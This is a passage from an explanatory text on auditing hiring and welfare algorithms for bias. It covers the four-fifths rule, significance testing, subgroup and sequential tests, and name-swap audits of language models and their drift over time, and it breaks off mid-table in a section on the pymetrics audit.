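The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 US hiring guidelines (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC, 2024). Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The employer can still defend the hiring tool by showing that it predicts or reflects job performance, known in the guidelines as validation.

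The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. The agencies usually look at the whole hiring process first, so a screening tool that disadvantages women might not be examined if later interviews make up for it.

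The rule may not last. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Employers could still calculate the ratio, but they would have no official threshold to compare it with.

The impact ratio can mislead when most people pass. If a tool passes 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men. People also confuse ratios with differences. Rates of 40 and 30 per cent differ by only ten percentage points, but their ratio is 0.75.

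### Two employers, opposite results

Suppose a small firm and a large one each use a screening tool. A two-proportion test measures how surprising the gap between men and women would be if the tool selected both at the same underlying rate. The tester divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. For the small firm, *p* is 0.35 and the standard error is 0.095, so a gap of 0.10 gives a z of 1.05.

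| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 20 of 50 (40%) | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) |
| Women selected | 15 of 50 (30%) | 1,800 of 5,000 (36%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 (fails four-fifths) | 0.90 (passes) |
| z | 1.05 | 4.12 |
| p-value | 0.29 | 0.00004 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | −9 to 29 points | 2 to 6 points |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the underlying rates were equal. It is not the probability that the tool is fair. By convention, testers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z above about 1.96 or below about −1.96.

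The small firm fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could easily be due to chance. If the tool had selected one fewer man and two more women, the ratio would have been 0.89. Two groups of 50 with the same underlying selection rate of 40 per cent would produce a ratio below 0.8 about 35 per cent of the time.

The large firm passes the rule, but chance is a very poor explanation for its gap. If women had passed at the men's rate, another 200 would have got through. The p-value doesn't show whether a gap of four percentage points is acceptable, which is a question of ethics and law. With enough applicants, even a gap of half a point would be statistically significant.

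The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value because it gives a range of gaps that fit the data. Across repeated samples, about 95 per cent of such ranges contain the true gap. The small firm's range runs from a slight advantage for women to a very large disadvantage, so the firm knows little about how its tool treats them.

### How many people a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Suppose a tool really selects 40 per cent of men and 32 per cent of women, which puts it exactly at the four-fifths limit. To have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level, the tester needs this many people in each group:

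*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.36 × 0.64) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.68)]² / 0.08² ≈ 564

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power, and 0.36 is the average of the two rates. With 50 people per group, as at the small firm, the power is only about 13 per cent. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

An error rate may cover only some of the people in a group. The welfare office checked 1,000 claims from people writing in a second language, but only the 500 claims without a mistake count towards the false positive rate. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, illustrates how much smaller real subgroups can be than the samples needed to detect a gap reliably. In its simulations, a test for a gap of 0.05 in its fairness metric had a power of 73 per cent with 8,000 patients per group and 88 per cent with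 12,000. The subgroups in its own data had a median of 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

### Showing that a gap is small

The small firm might truthfully report "no significant difference" between men and women, but a test with so few people would usually miss even a serious gap. A firm that wants this result could get it by testing fewer people.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the firm. The tester chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. They do if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. The interval is 90 per cent because the method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent level.

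| Men and women selected | Gap, with 90% interval | Shown to be within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 and 15 of 50 | 10 points (−5.6 to 25.6) | No |
| 2,000 of 5,000 and 1,800 of 5,000 | 4 points (2.4 to 5.6) | No |
| 2,000 of 5,000 and 1,950 of 5,000 | 1 point (−0.6 to 2.6) | Yes |

The large firm narrowly fails with a margin of five points but would pass with six, so it should choose the margin before seeing the data. An equivalence test also needs many people. If a tool really selected 40 per cent of both groups, a tester would need about 1,650 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gap is under five points.

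### Unfairness hidden in combinations of groups

Comparing men with women and Black people with white people can miss serious unfairness to a group defined by both sex and race. In an example similar to one in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), a tool assesses 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. It selects every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. Neither comparison shows a gap, because the tool selects exactly half of each sex and half of each race, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

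Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen unintentionally. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), a follow-up on four real datasets, found that models trained for accuracy and required to be fair only on single attributes treated some subgroups substantially unfairly. Adding fairness requirements for subgroups made the models much fairer, with a mild loss of accuracy.

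Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes difficult, since ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding unfairly treated subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroup, so auditors should not expect a fast method that always works. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) offers an efficient method for a restricted version of the problem and proves strong limits on extending it. In practice, an auditor can train an ordinary model to predict who gets wrong flags based on people's protected attributes, then examine the groups it picks out. This often works, but failing to find an unfairly treated group doesn't prove that none exists.

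A search over every possible group will also flag any imperfect program, because the program is "unfair" to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by considering only groups that a fairly simple rule can describe. They also multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so a severe problem in a small group can count for less than a slight one in a large group. Bias bounties that pay by overall improvement can have the same effect.

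### Testing many groups at once

If the welfare office runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level on a perfectly fair program, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 per cent. If the office published only the significant results, it would be presenting chance variation as evidence of unfairness.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of *any* false alarm below 5 per cent, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a rising threshold.

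Suppose five subgroups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.01 for all of them and flags only one. Benjamini–Hochberg compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 respectively, and flags four.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the right correction depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Certifying that a program treats a group acceptably needs a stricter correction than flagging a problem, because a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. Their method resamples the data many times, records how far the estimates for all the groups differ from the originals, and sets margins of error wide enough for every certificate to be correct at once, with a chosen probability. Certifying that each gap is smaller than a tolerance amounts to an equivalence test for many groups.

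They applied both approaches to ProPublica's data on COMPAS. With 90 per cent confidence, Black defendants with a higher-risk label were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with that label. This supports Northpointe's defence that its labels were no less reliable for Black defendants. They then looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average, allowing about 10 per cent of the flags to be false. The method flagged nearly every subgroup under 25. Among Black defendants, it traced the high false positive rate to younger people, which a comparison by race alone would not have revealed.

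If auditors use data to find a subgroup that a model may treat unfairly, they need fresh data to test whether it does. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the records, searching in one part and testing in the other. More recent methods are designed to make the search more sensitive. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), a test for systematic shifts in a model's errors detected unfairness far more often than one based on shuffling the data. Its power remained high when the minority was only 20 per cent of a sample of 500. The simulated conditions were fairly simple, though, and real subgroups are often much smaller.

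### Groups too small for the usual test

The two-proportion test relies on an approximation that is unreliable when counts are low. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use a conventional test if at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 rejected, both inside the group and outside it. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible and updates that assumption with the counts. A computer then draws thousands of plausible pairs of rates and calculates the gap for each. They report a disparity if the interval containing the middle 95 per cent of those gaps excludes zero.

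*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) criticised earlier Bayesian work because it gave better estimates but did not support the analysis that a confidence interval allows. Ferrara and colleagues answer much of that criticism by using Bayesian intervals in a formal test.

No method can show much about a group with only a handful of people. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a program rejects 30 per cent of people overall, it must reject at least 6 members of a group of 10 before their test finds that the group is at a disadvantage. If the program rejects 90 per cent overall, the test can't find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the program rejects every member. The welfare office can collect data for longer, recruit more people from small groups or combine groups that have a similar experience. If none of these is possible, it should report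 the interval and say that the data can't show whether the gap is real. Individual complaints then become more important.

### Checking again as data arrive

An office that tests each month's claims separately at the 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the program is fair throughout. Stopping as soon as a result looks significant also makes false alarms more likely. The office could set the number of tests in advance and correct for it, but waiting for a fixed sample could let an unfair program harm people for months.

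Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that an auditor can check after every case. An imaginary sceptic starts with £1 and bets that the program treats two groups differently. In the welfare example, each round compares one correct claim from a second-language writer with one from a fluent writer. If the sceptic bets half her money that the program is harder on second-language writers, the possible results are:

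- **It flags only the second-language claim:** her money grows by half.
- **It flags only the fluent claim:** she loses half.
- **It flags both or neither:** her money stays the same.

If the program is fair, the auditor can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality her chance of *ever* reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore stop as soon as she reaches £20 and report unfairness at the 5 per cent level. With the office's false positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent, that would typically take 60 to 70 pairs. The actual method uses past results to set how much to bet and on which group, so her winnings would grow more slowly at first.

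Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. The conventional tests raised far too many false alarms without a correction, and with one they usually took longer than the betting test to detect unfairness. The betting test's guarantee also held when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

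The method can ignore gaps below a chosen size, so the office need not flag trivial differences. It can also reweight unevenly collected data. If investigators are twice as likely to check claims from one district, each checked claim from that district can count half as much, provided the office knows the checking rates.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) extends this approach to many groups. With ten groups and a sceptic for each, a Bonferroni-style test raises an alarm only when one sceptic has £200. If each has only £1.50, none is close to that, but multiplying the ten amounts gives about £58, well over the £20 needed. Multiplying works badly when only one group has a problem, because the other sceptics' losses cancel that sceptic's gains. The paper therefore combines methods into a test that is about as fast as Bonferroni when few groups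 are affected and much faster when many are. An alarm means that the program fails at least one group, and the office then has to find out which.

### Faults in the data

More data reduces the effect of chance but does not correct faulty records. The usual formulas also assume that cases are independent, but claims completed with the same adviser's help may contain the same mistakes, and repeated answers from a language model can also be related.

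Suppose the large firm's 5,000 men and 5,000 women came in batches of 20, each from a single agency, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each batch. Statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group would carry about as much information as 1,724 independent people, and z would drop from 4.1 to 2.4. To account for the correlation, the tester can resample whole batches instead of individuals, or use standard errors designed for clustered data.

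Missing demographic data can change the size and even the direction of a measured gap. Suppose a tool selects 160 of 400 men and 140 of 400 women, so women's selection rate is 87.5 per cent of men's. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 10 of them. Depending on the sex of those 100 applicants, women's selection rate could be anywhere from 69 per cent of men's to 12 per cent above it. The tester should report that range as well as the figure for people who stated their sex.

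Some testers guess missing demographic information from names or addresses. If guesses about sex are wrong 20 per cent of the time in two equally large groups, and the errors are unrelated to selection, true selection rates of 40 and 30 per cent will look like 38 and 32. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. If the errors are related to selection, the guesses could also exaggerate a gap. Asking people directly is better, with a clear explanation and safeguards that keep the answers from whoever makes the decision. Where that is impossible, the tester can check the guesses against answers from a smaller group.

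Outcome labels can also be biased, as with the arrests used to measure reoffending in the COMPAS dispute. In the welfare example, the program wrongly flagged 100 of 500 correct claims from second-language writers. If investigators trusted the flags and wrongly recorded mistakes in 50 of those 100 claims, the measured false positive rate would be 50 out of 450, or 11 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. A bigger sample would only make the office more confident in the wrong number. The office could have a random sample of claims checked by staff who don't know what the program decided or which group the claimant belongs to.

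### Who can check the numbers

A statistical result is useful for accountability because other people can reproduce and contest it. Cherian and Candès could test age groups seven years after ProPublica's investigation because the data were available and included age. A critic who disagrees with a cut-off, margin or correction can change it, rerun the test and publish the new result, which is much harder to do with a panel's impressions.

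This works only for the groups and outcomes that somebody recorded. The EEOC's guidelines tell employers to keep records by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has no data on adverse impact and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, enforcement agencies may infer that its hiring process has an adverse impact.

In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so investigators could not calculate impact ratios from them, but did use them to decide where to look. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage discrimination against people outside minority groups, and that the agency can still subpoena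 data when it investigates. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that erasing the data won't erase discrimination and will make it harder to prove.

Even good records of race and sex would not help applicants who stammer and get cut off by the retailer's video tool. Nobody can calculate an impact ratio for them unless the retailer asks about speech impairments.

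## Testing language models with matched cases, and how long the result holds

The retailer can't calculate an impact ratio for applicants who stammer, but it could ask actors to record the same interview answers with and without a stammer and compare the tool's scores. This is a matched-case test, in which a tester gives a system cases that are identical except for one personal attribute, so differences in qualifications can't explain a gap in the scores. The tester also needs no records of anyone's race, sex or disability. The method works best with written cases, since the tester can change a name without changing anything else.

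### From newspaper advertisements to language models

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) made the method famous with a study of human employers, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers, and randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks, with a callback rate of roughly 9.7 per cent against 6.5 per cent. A better résumé also increased callbacks more for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones.

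A language model is easier to test than an employer because it can assess every version of the same applicant, with no memory of the other versions if each request starts a new conversation.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), an early application of the method, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, pronouns, title and college, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Eight language models then rated each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

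The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants higher than White ones. The researchers' *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"* puts the resulting gaps in hiring rates at a few percentage points. In the published version of the study (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias during training may have caused the gaps, but they did not test this.

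A model can pass such a test and still be unfair, because it can infer a person's group from other details. When Gaebler and colleagues removed the obvious signs of identity from the real applications, impact ratios hardly changed, and a statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately. The retailer therefore also needs to check selection rates among real applicants.

### Designing the test

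The test should use the product's actual prompt and settings, and the prompt should stay fixed throughout. Realistic detail can change the result. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context about the job.

Next, the tester chooses which details to vary. Changing several at once can make the identity more obvious, but the tester then can't tell which one affected the result. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by about 1 to 3 per cent. However, the male versions also used words such as "technical" where the female ones had "understanding". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers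 varied the words and the identity separately. The male-coded words raised the estimate every time. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one when they acted as a senior expert.

The tester should also check that the model associates each cue with the intended group, by asking it separately to guess the applicant's group. In Keita and colleagues' check, models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They identified Native American versions in 48 per cent of answers and White versions in 8 per cent, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell.

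A model's answers to the same request vary, so the tester has to repeat each request and measure the variation. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe a mistake they made at this stage. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six group averages with the difference between two repeated runs. The gap was 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so almost all of the apparent bias came from the comparison itself.

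Repeating requests does not make up for having too few names. Suppose a tester uses three names for each of two groups and sends 1,000 requests with each name. The model scores five of the names alike but marks the sixth down by three points, perhaps because a notorious criminal had it. That group's average falls by one point, and with 3,000 requests per group the gap looks certain. The gap is real for those six names but would probably disappear with new ones. To draw a conclusion about the group, the tester has to treat the name as the unit of analysis, which leaves three observations per group instead of 3,000. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each racial or ethnic group and put no name on more than 12 résumés.

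### What a name signals besides group membership

A name can also suggest a person's age, education, income or citizenship. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the names used for one race tend to be chosen by more educated mothers than the names used for the other. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations that reuses the names, puts 11 of the 18 names for one race in the highest band for mothers' education and none of the 14 it lists for the other. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names, but a language model might make that inference.

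Morla and colleagues asked models what the names they used suggested. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social status they assigned to the names closely followed race. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested favoured female names, stereotypically White names, and names that were more popular or that people associate with older generations. If a tester gives one racial group popular names and the other rare ones, a preference for popular names will look like racial bias.

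This limits what the tester can claim, though it matters less to the applicant, who loses the interview whatever the model inferred from her name. The test can show that the tool gives lower scores to applicants with these names, but the tester needs more evidence to show that race is the reason. The tester could choose names from each group that suggest similar levels of education, or signal the group in another way, such as membership of a society for Black engineers, and see whether the gap remains. It may not, since *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, based on 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the size and even the direction of the measured bias.

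### What current hiring studies find

The largest recent comparison of models suggests that newer ones no longer reproduce the bias Bertrand and Mullainathan found. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a Black or a White name, and asked whether to call each applicant back. A pair reveals a preference only when the two answers differ. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs. It called back only the applicant with the White name in 953 of these and only the applicant with the Black name in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.1% of all 24,024.

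None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and most significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the other 12 models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The pattern across the newer models is well supported, but the claim that bias reversed between generations depends on a single old model.

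Other studies disagree about that model too. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher, although they set a different task and may have used a different version. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment by An and colleagues with about 361,000 fictitious résumés and five models, including a version of GPT-3.5. The models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. In four of the hiring tests by Morla and colleagues, the gaps were small and White men's names scored lowest.

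A preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as the demographic cues in the names.

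The retailer therefore can't rely on a published result, even one for the model its own tool uses. For instance, Gao and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer and turned off reasoning in the newer OpenAI models. A product that writes an assessment before scoring an applicant might behave differently.

### Higher in the ranking, but no likelier to win

An average score can also hide differences at the top and bottom of a ranking. Botelho and Wang (2026), in *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, had GPT models evaluate identical startup pitches under different founders' names. Across 26,000 evaluations, the models did not systematically give minority founders lower scores. They avoided ranking women and minority founders last, but did not make them more likely to win.

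If a fund finances only the best of ten pitches, a founder gains nothing by moving from tenth place to eighth. An auditor who counted how often each group ranked last would still report that the model treated her group well.

Botelho and Wang also showed GPT the pitches alongside a second opinion that imitated human bias. GPT corrected the opinion more readily when the bias referred openly to identity than when it took the form of ordinary business criticism, but even then the corrections were limited. The researchers call this "symbolic compliance", meaning that the model suppresses obvious discrimination without really changing how it evaluates people. This is plausible, though the rankings alone can't show why the model avoided last place. For the retailer, the practical lesson is to test whether applicants get past the cut-off, since that is the result that matters to them.

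### The same test, a year later

All these studies describe models at a single point in time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether such a result still holds a year later, using 248,400 requests in three waves over 13 months. The prompt told each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short pitch, decide whether to invest and, if so, name an amount in euros. In the first two waves, every model read the same pitch, for an AI tool that teaches languages.

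The profiles differed only in the founder's name and university. Facchini used 36 names, three for each combination of two genders and six origin groups, and paired each name with six universities. Three were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This produced 216 profiles, and each model assessed every profile 25 times, making 5,400 requests per run.

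The first wave, in September 2025, covered four models. When Facchini returned a year later, only one was still available in the same way.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting platform withdrew it in May 2026 from the service Facchini had used |
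| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI still offered it under the same identifier, but its results had changed |

The second wave tested GPT-4.1 again, along with newer models from the same four providers and one from Anthropic. The third wave, five weeks later, tested six models on the original pitch and five other pitches.

Facchini measured each effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. In 2025 GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, and the standard deviation was about €36,000, so *d* was 0.47. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would get more than a randomly chosen non-elite one about 63 per cent of the time. A year later *d* was 0.37, which corresponds to about 60 per cent. By convention, researchers call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

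The test covered nine effects, including gender, origin and the country of the university. The last two columns below give p-values for the change, corrected for multiple testing.

| Effect on the amount GPT-4.1 invested | *d* in 2025 | *d* in 2026 | p, by request | p, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| French name instead of White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | below 0.001 | 0.131 |
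| Chinese university instead of US | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.357 | 1.000 |

An auditor who treated every request as independent would report several changes. When Facchini analysed the results by name, no single change remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a joint test of all nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005. The results are good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but not that any particular effect did, including the premium for elite education.

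The stricter analysis was necessary for gender and origin. In 2025 the variance in average amounts between names in the same group was about three times what differences between repeated requests alone would have produced. Analysing by request would therefore have overstated the amount of evidence about a group roughly threefold. The stricter analysis was probably too strict for education, because each name appeared with both kinds of university.

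Ordinary variation between runs is another possible explanation. When Facchini retested GPT-4.1 after five weeks, the education premium was 0.38, almost the same as before. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same period, although its model identifier had not changed. Each model was retested only once, so the normal amount of variation is unknown.

The cause of the change in GPT-4.1 is also unknown. Facchini reused the exact 2025 prompts, so different wording can't be the cause. OpenAI may have changed its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings, or replaced the model. The 2025 responses contain no record of which version produced them, so the data can't distinguish these possibilities.

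The direction of the education premium was much more stable than its size. The premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers. In the last wave, it was significantly positive in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, but that each piece of evidence applies only to the model tested and the date of the test. The results support this conclusion for elite education, but GPT-4.1's apparent preference for French names shows that other effects may not last.

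The premium for elite universities also took a different form in newer models. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others. Among funded founders, those from elite universities received €30,435 more on average. In the newer model, the gap in funding decisions was 33 points and the gap in amounts was €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement and missed the wider gap in funding decisions.

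Even *d* can mislead when models differ in how much their answers vary. Between Mistral's two models, the premium fell from €24,084 to €19,691, but *d* rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the standard deviation dropped from €106,000 to €39,000. A report should also give the gap in euros.

The study covers only one task. Elite education is not a protected attribute, and an investor may have sound reasons to value it, so the premium is not in itself evidence of unfairness. Facchini also did not check how people or models perceived the 36 names, which GPT-4o generated. The study is most useful as evidence of how quickly an audit result can become out of date, and the disappearance of three of the four models is stronger evidence of this than any of the statistics.

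### Re-testing when the model changes

The retailer should record the date and configuration of each test, the model it requested, and the version that the provider's system reported using. If a rejected applicant complains eight months later, the retailer can then check whether the test covered the model that scored her.

Facchini examined the documents of the five providers and the platform that hosted DeepSeek's models, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. The notice periods promised in the documentation ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months for generally available models, but gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411 respectively. A model can therefore be changed or withdrawn before its next yearly audit, the interval some laws require.

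Some changes are easy to miss. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in a changelog, but a customer's software could have kept using the old name without an error. Choosing a fixed version, where the provider offers one, reduces the risk of an unnoticed change but doesn't remove it. Even Anthropic, which makes the firmest promise that a fixed version will stay the same, excludes safety filters, routing and default settings from that promise.

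The retailer should therefore test again after a new model, a redirection or a retirement notice. It should keep its matched cases and rerun them unchanged, ideally on the old and new models on the same day. Facchini could do this only for OpenAI's models, so the other comparisons mix the effect of a new model with the effect of a year passing. Running the cases twice on the current model first would give the retailer some idea of how much the results normally vary. It should also repeat the test from time to time even when nobody has announced a change.

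A quick re-test will detect only large changes. When analysed by name, Facchini's 5,400 requests per run gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in *d* of 0.18 for elite education, but the same chance for origin groups required a change of between 0.26 and 0.35. A retailer worried about bias against particular groups should spend its budget on more names rather than more requests per name. If it finds no significant change, it still needs an equivalence test before it can say that the old result holds.

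The retailer buys its tool from a vendor, which may rent the model from an AI company, in which case news of a change has to pass through two businesses. The contract could require the vendor to pass on every notice and to supply the version record for each score. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when to update the model, so it can wait for the results of the new test.

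## Carrying out an expert audit

The retailer can rerun its matched cases whenever the vendor changes the tool, but the scores won't show how the vendor built it or whether anyone there checks new versions before release. An expert auditor can ask the vendor for evidence of both and compare it with a written standard.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides an audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Its framework is for companies that audit their own systems before launch, but outside auditors can work in the same order. The table below separates interviews from mapping, splits reflection into judging and reporting, and adds a follow-up.

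| Step | What the auditor does | What the step should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope and standard | Reviews the system's purpose and the principles the company has committed to | An ethical review of the planned use and an assessment of its social impact |
| Map the system | Identifies its parts, the people responsible and those it affects | A system map, a list of contacts and a first list of possible failures |
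| Collect documents | Gathers records of the data, the model and earlier decisions | A checklist of what exists and what is missing |
| Interview staff | Asks how people actually built and tested the system | Transcripts or a written summary |
| Test | Tries to trigger the failures on the list | Test results and a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity |
| Judge the evidence | Compares the results with the standard | A revised risk analysis |
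| Report | Sets out the findings and agrees remedies with the engineers | A summary report, a file of supporting evidence and a plan for repairs |
| Follow up | Checks the repairs | A record of each repair and its new test result |

### From scope to follow-up

Raji and colleagues apply their framework to two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse. During scoping, the auditors ask what the system is for, whom it could affect and how badly, and they do little with the system itself. An error by the photo booth may only annoy customers, but an error by the screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

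Auditors can use failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace engineering, to list the ways each part of a system could fail and what would happen if it did. For the booth, the list includes the risks that the detector misreads autistic people's expressions and that it works poorly for people from cultures with different customs about smiling in photographs.

Interviews can reveal decisions that no document records. An engineer might have set the screening tool to miss fewer cases even though it would then raise more false alarms, which is a choice about values that managers may never have discussed.

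Two documents are especially useful: a datasheet, which describes how developers collected the training data, and a model card, which gives a model's intended use and its results for different groups. About 78 per cent of the people in the booth's training images are 45 or younger, so the auditors should test the booth on older faces. If a document is missing, they can ask the product team to write it, but should note that it was written during the audit. Open questions work better than a checklist. For example, "How did you assess ethical risks?" is harder to dismiss than "Did you assess ethical risks?"

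Testing starts with the failures that matter most. For the screening tool, auditors could run matched-case tests on details of a family's profile that correlate with race or poverty. If they find a gap between groups, the engineers will want to know how small a gap is acceptable. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to answer, so auditors should agree on a threshold with the company during scoping.

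Auditors might recommend more varied training images for the booth and a setting that lets customers choose the automatic trigger. For the screening tool, the right recommendation might be to cancel the project. Auditors cannot recommend that if the company allows them to suggest only improvements.

At the follow-up, the auditor should repeat the tests that the system failed and some that it passed, because repairing one part of a machine-learning system can alter its behaviour elsewhere.

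### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics, whose "third-party audit" caused a public dispute, sold candidate screening based on games. An employer's best staff in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, played 12 short games that supposedly measure mental traits. Pymetrics then trained a model to pick out applicants who played similarly. Before release, the model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule when applied to a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and ethnicity.

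*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how a team from Northeastern University examined this process in the summer of 2020, asking five questions.

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
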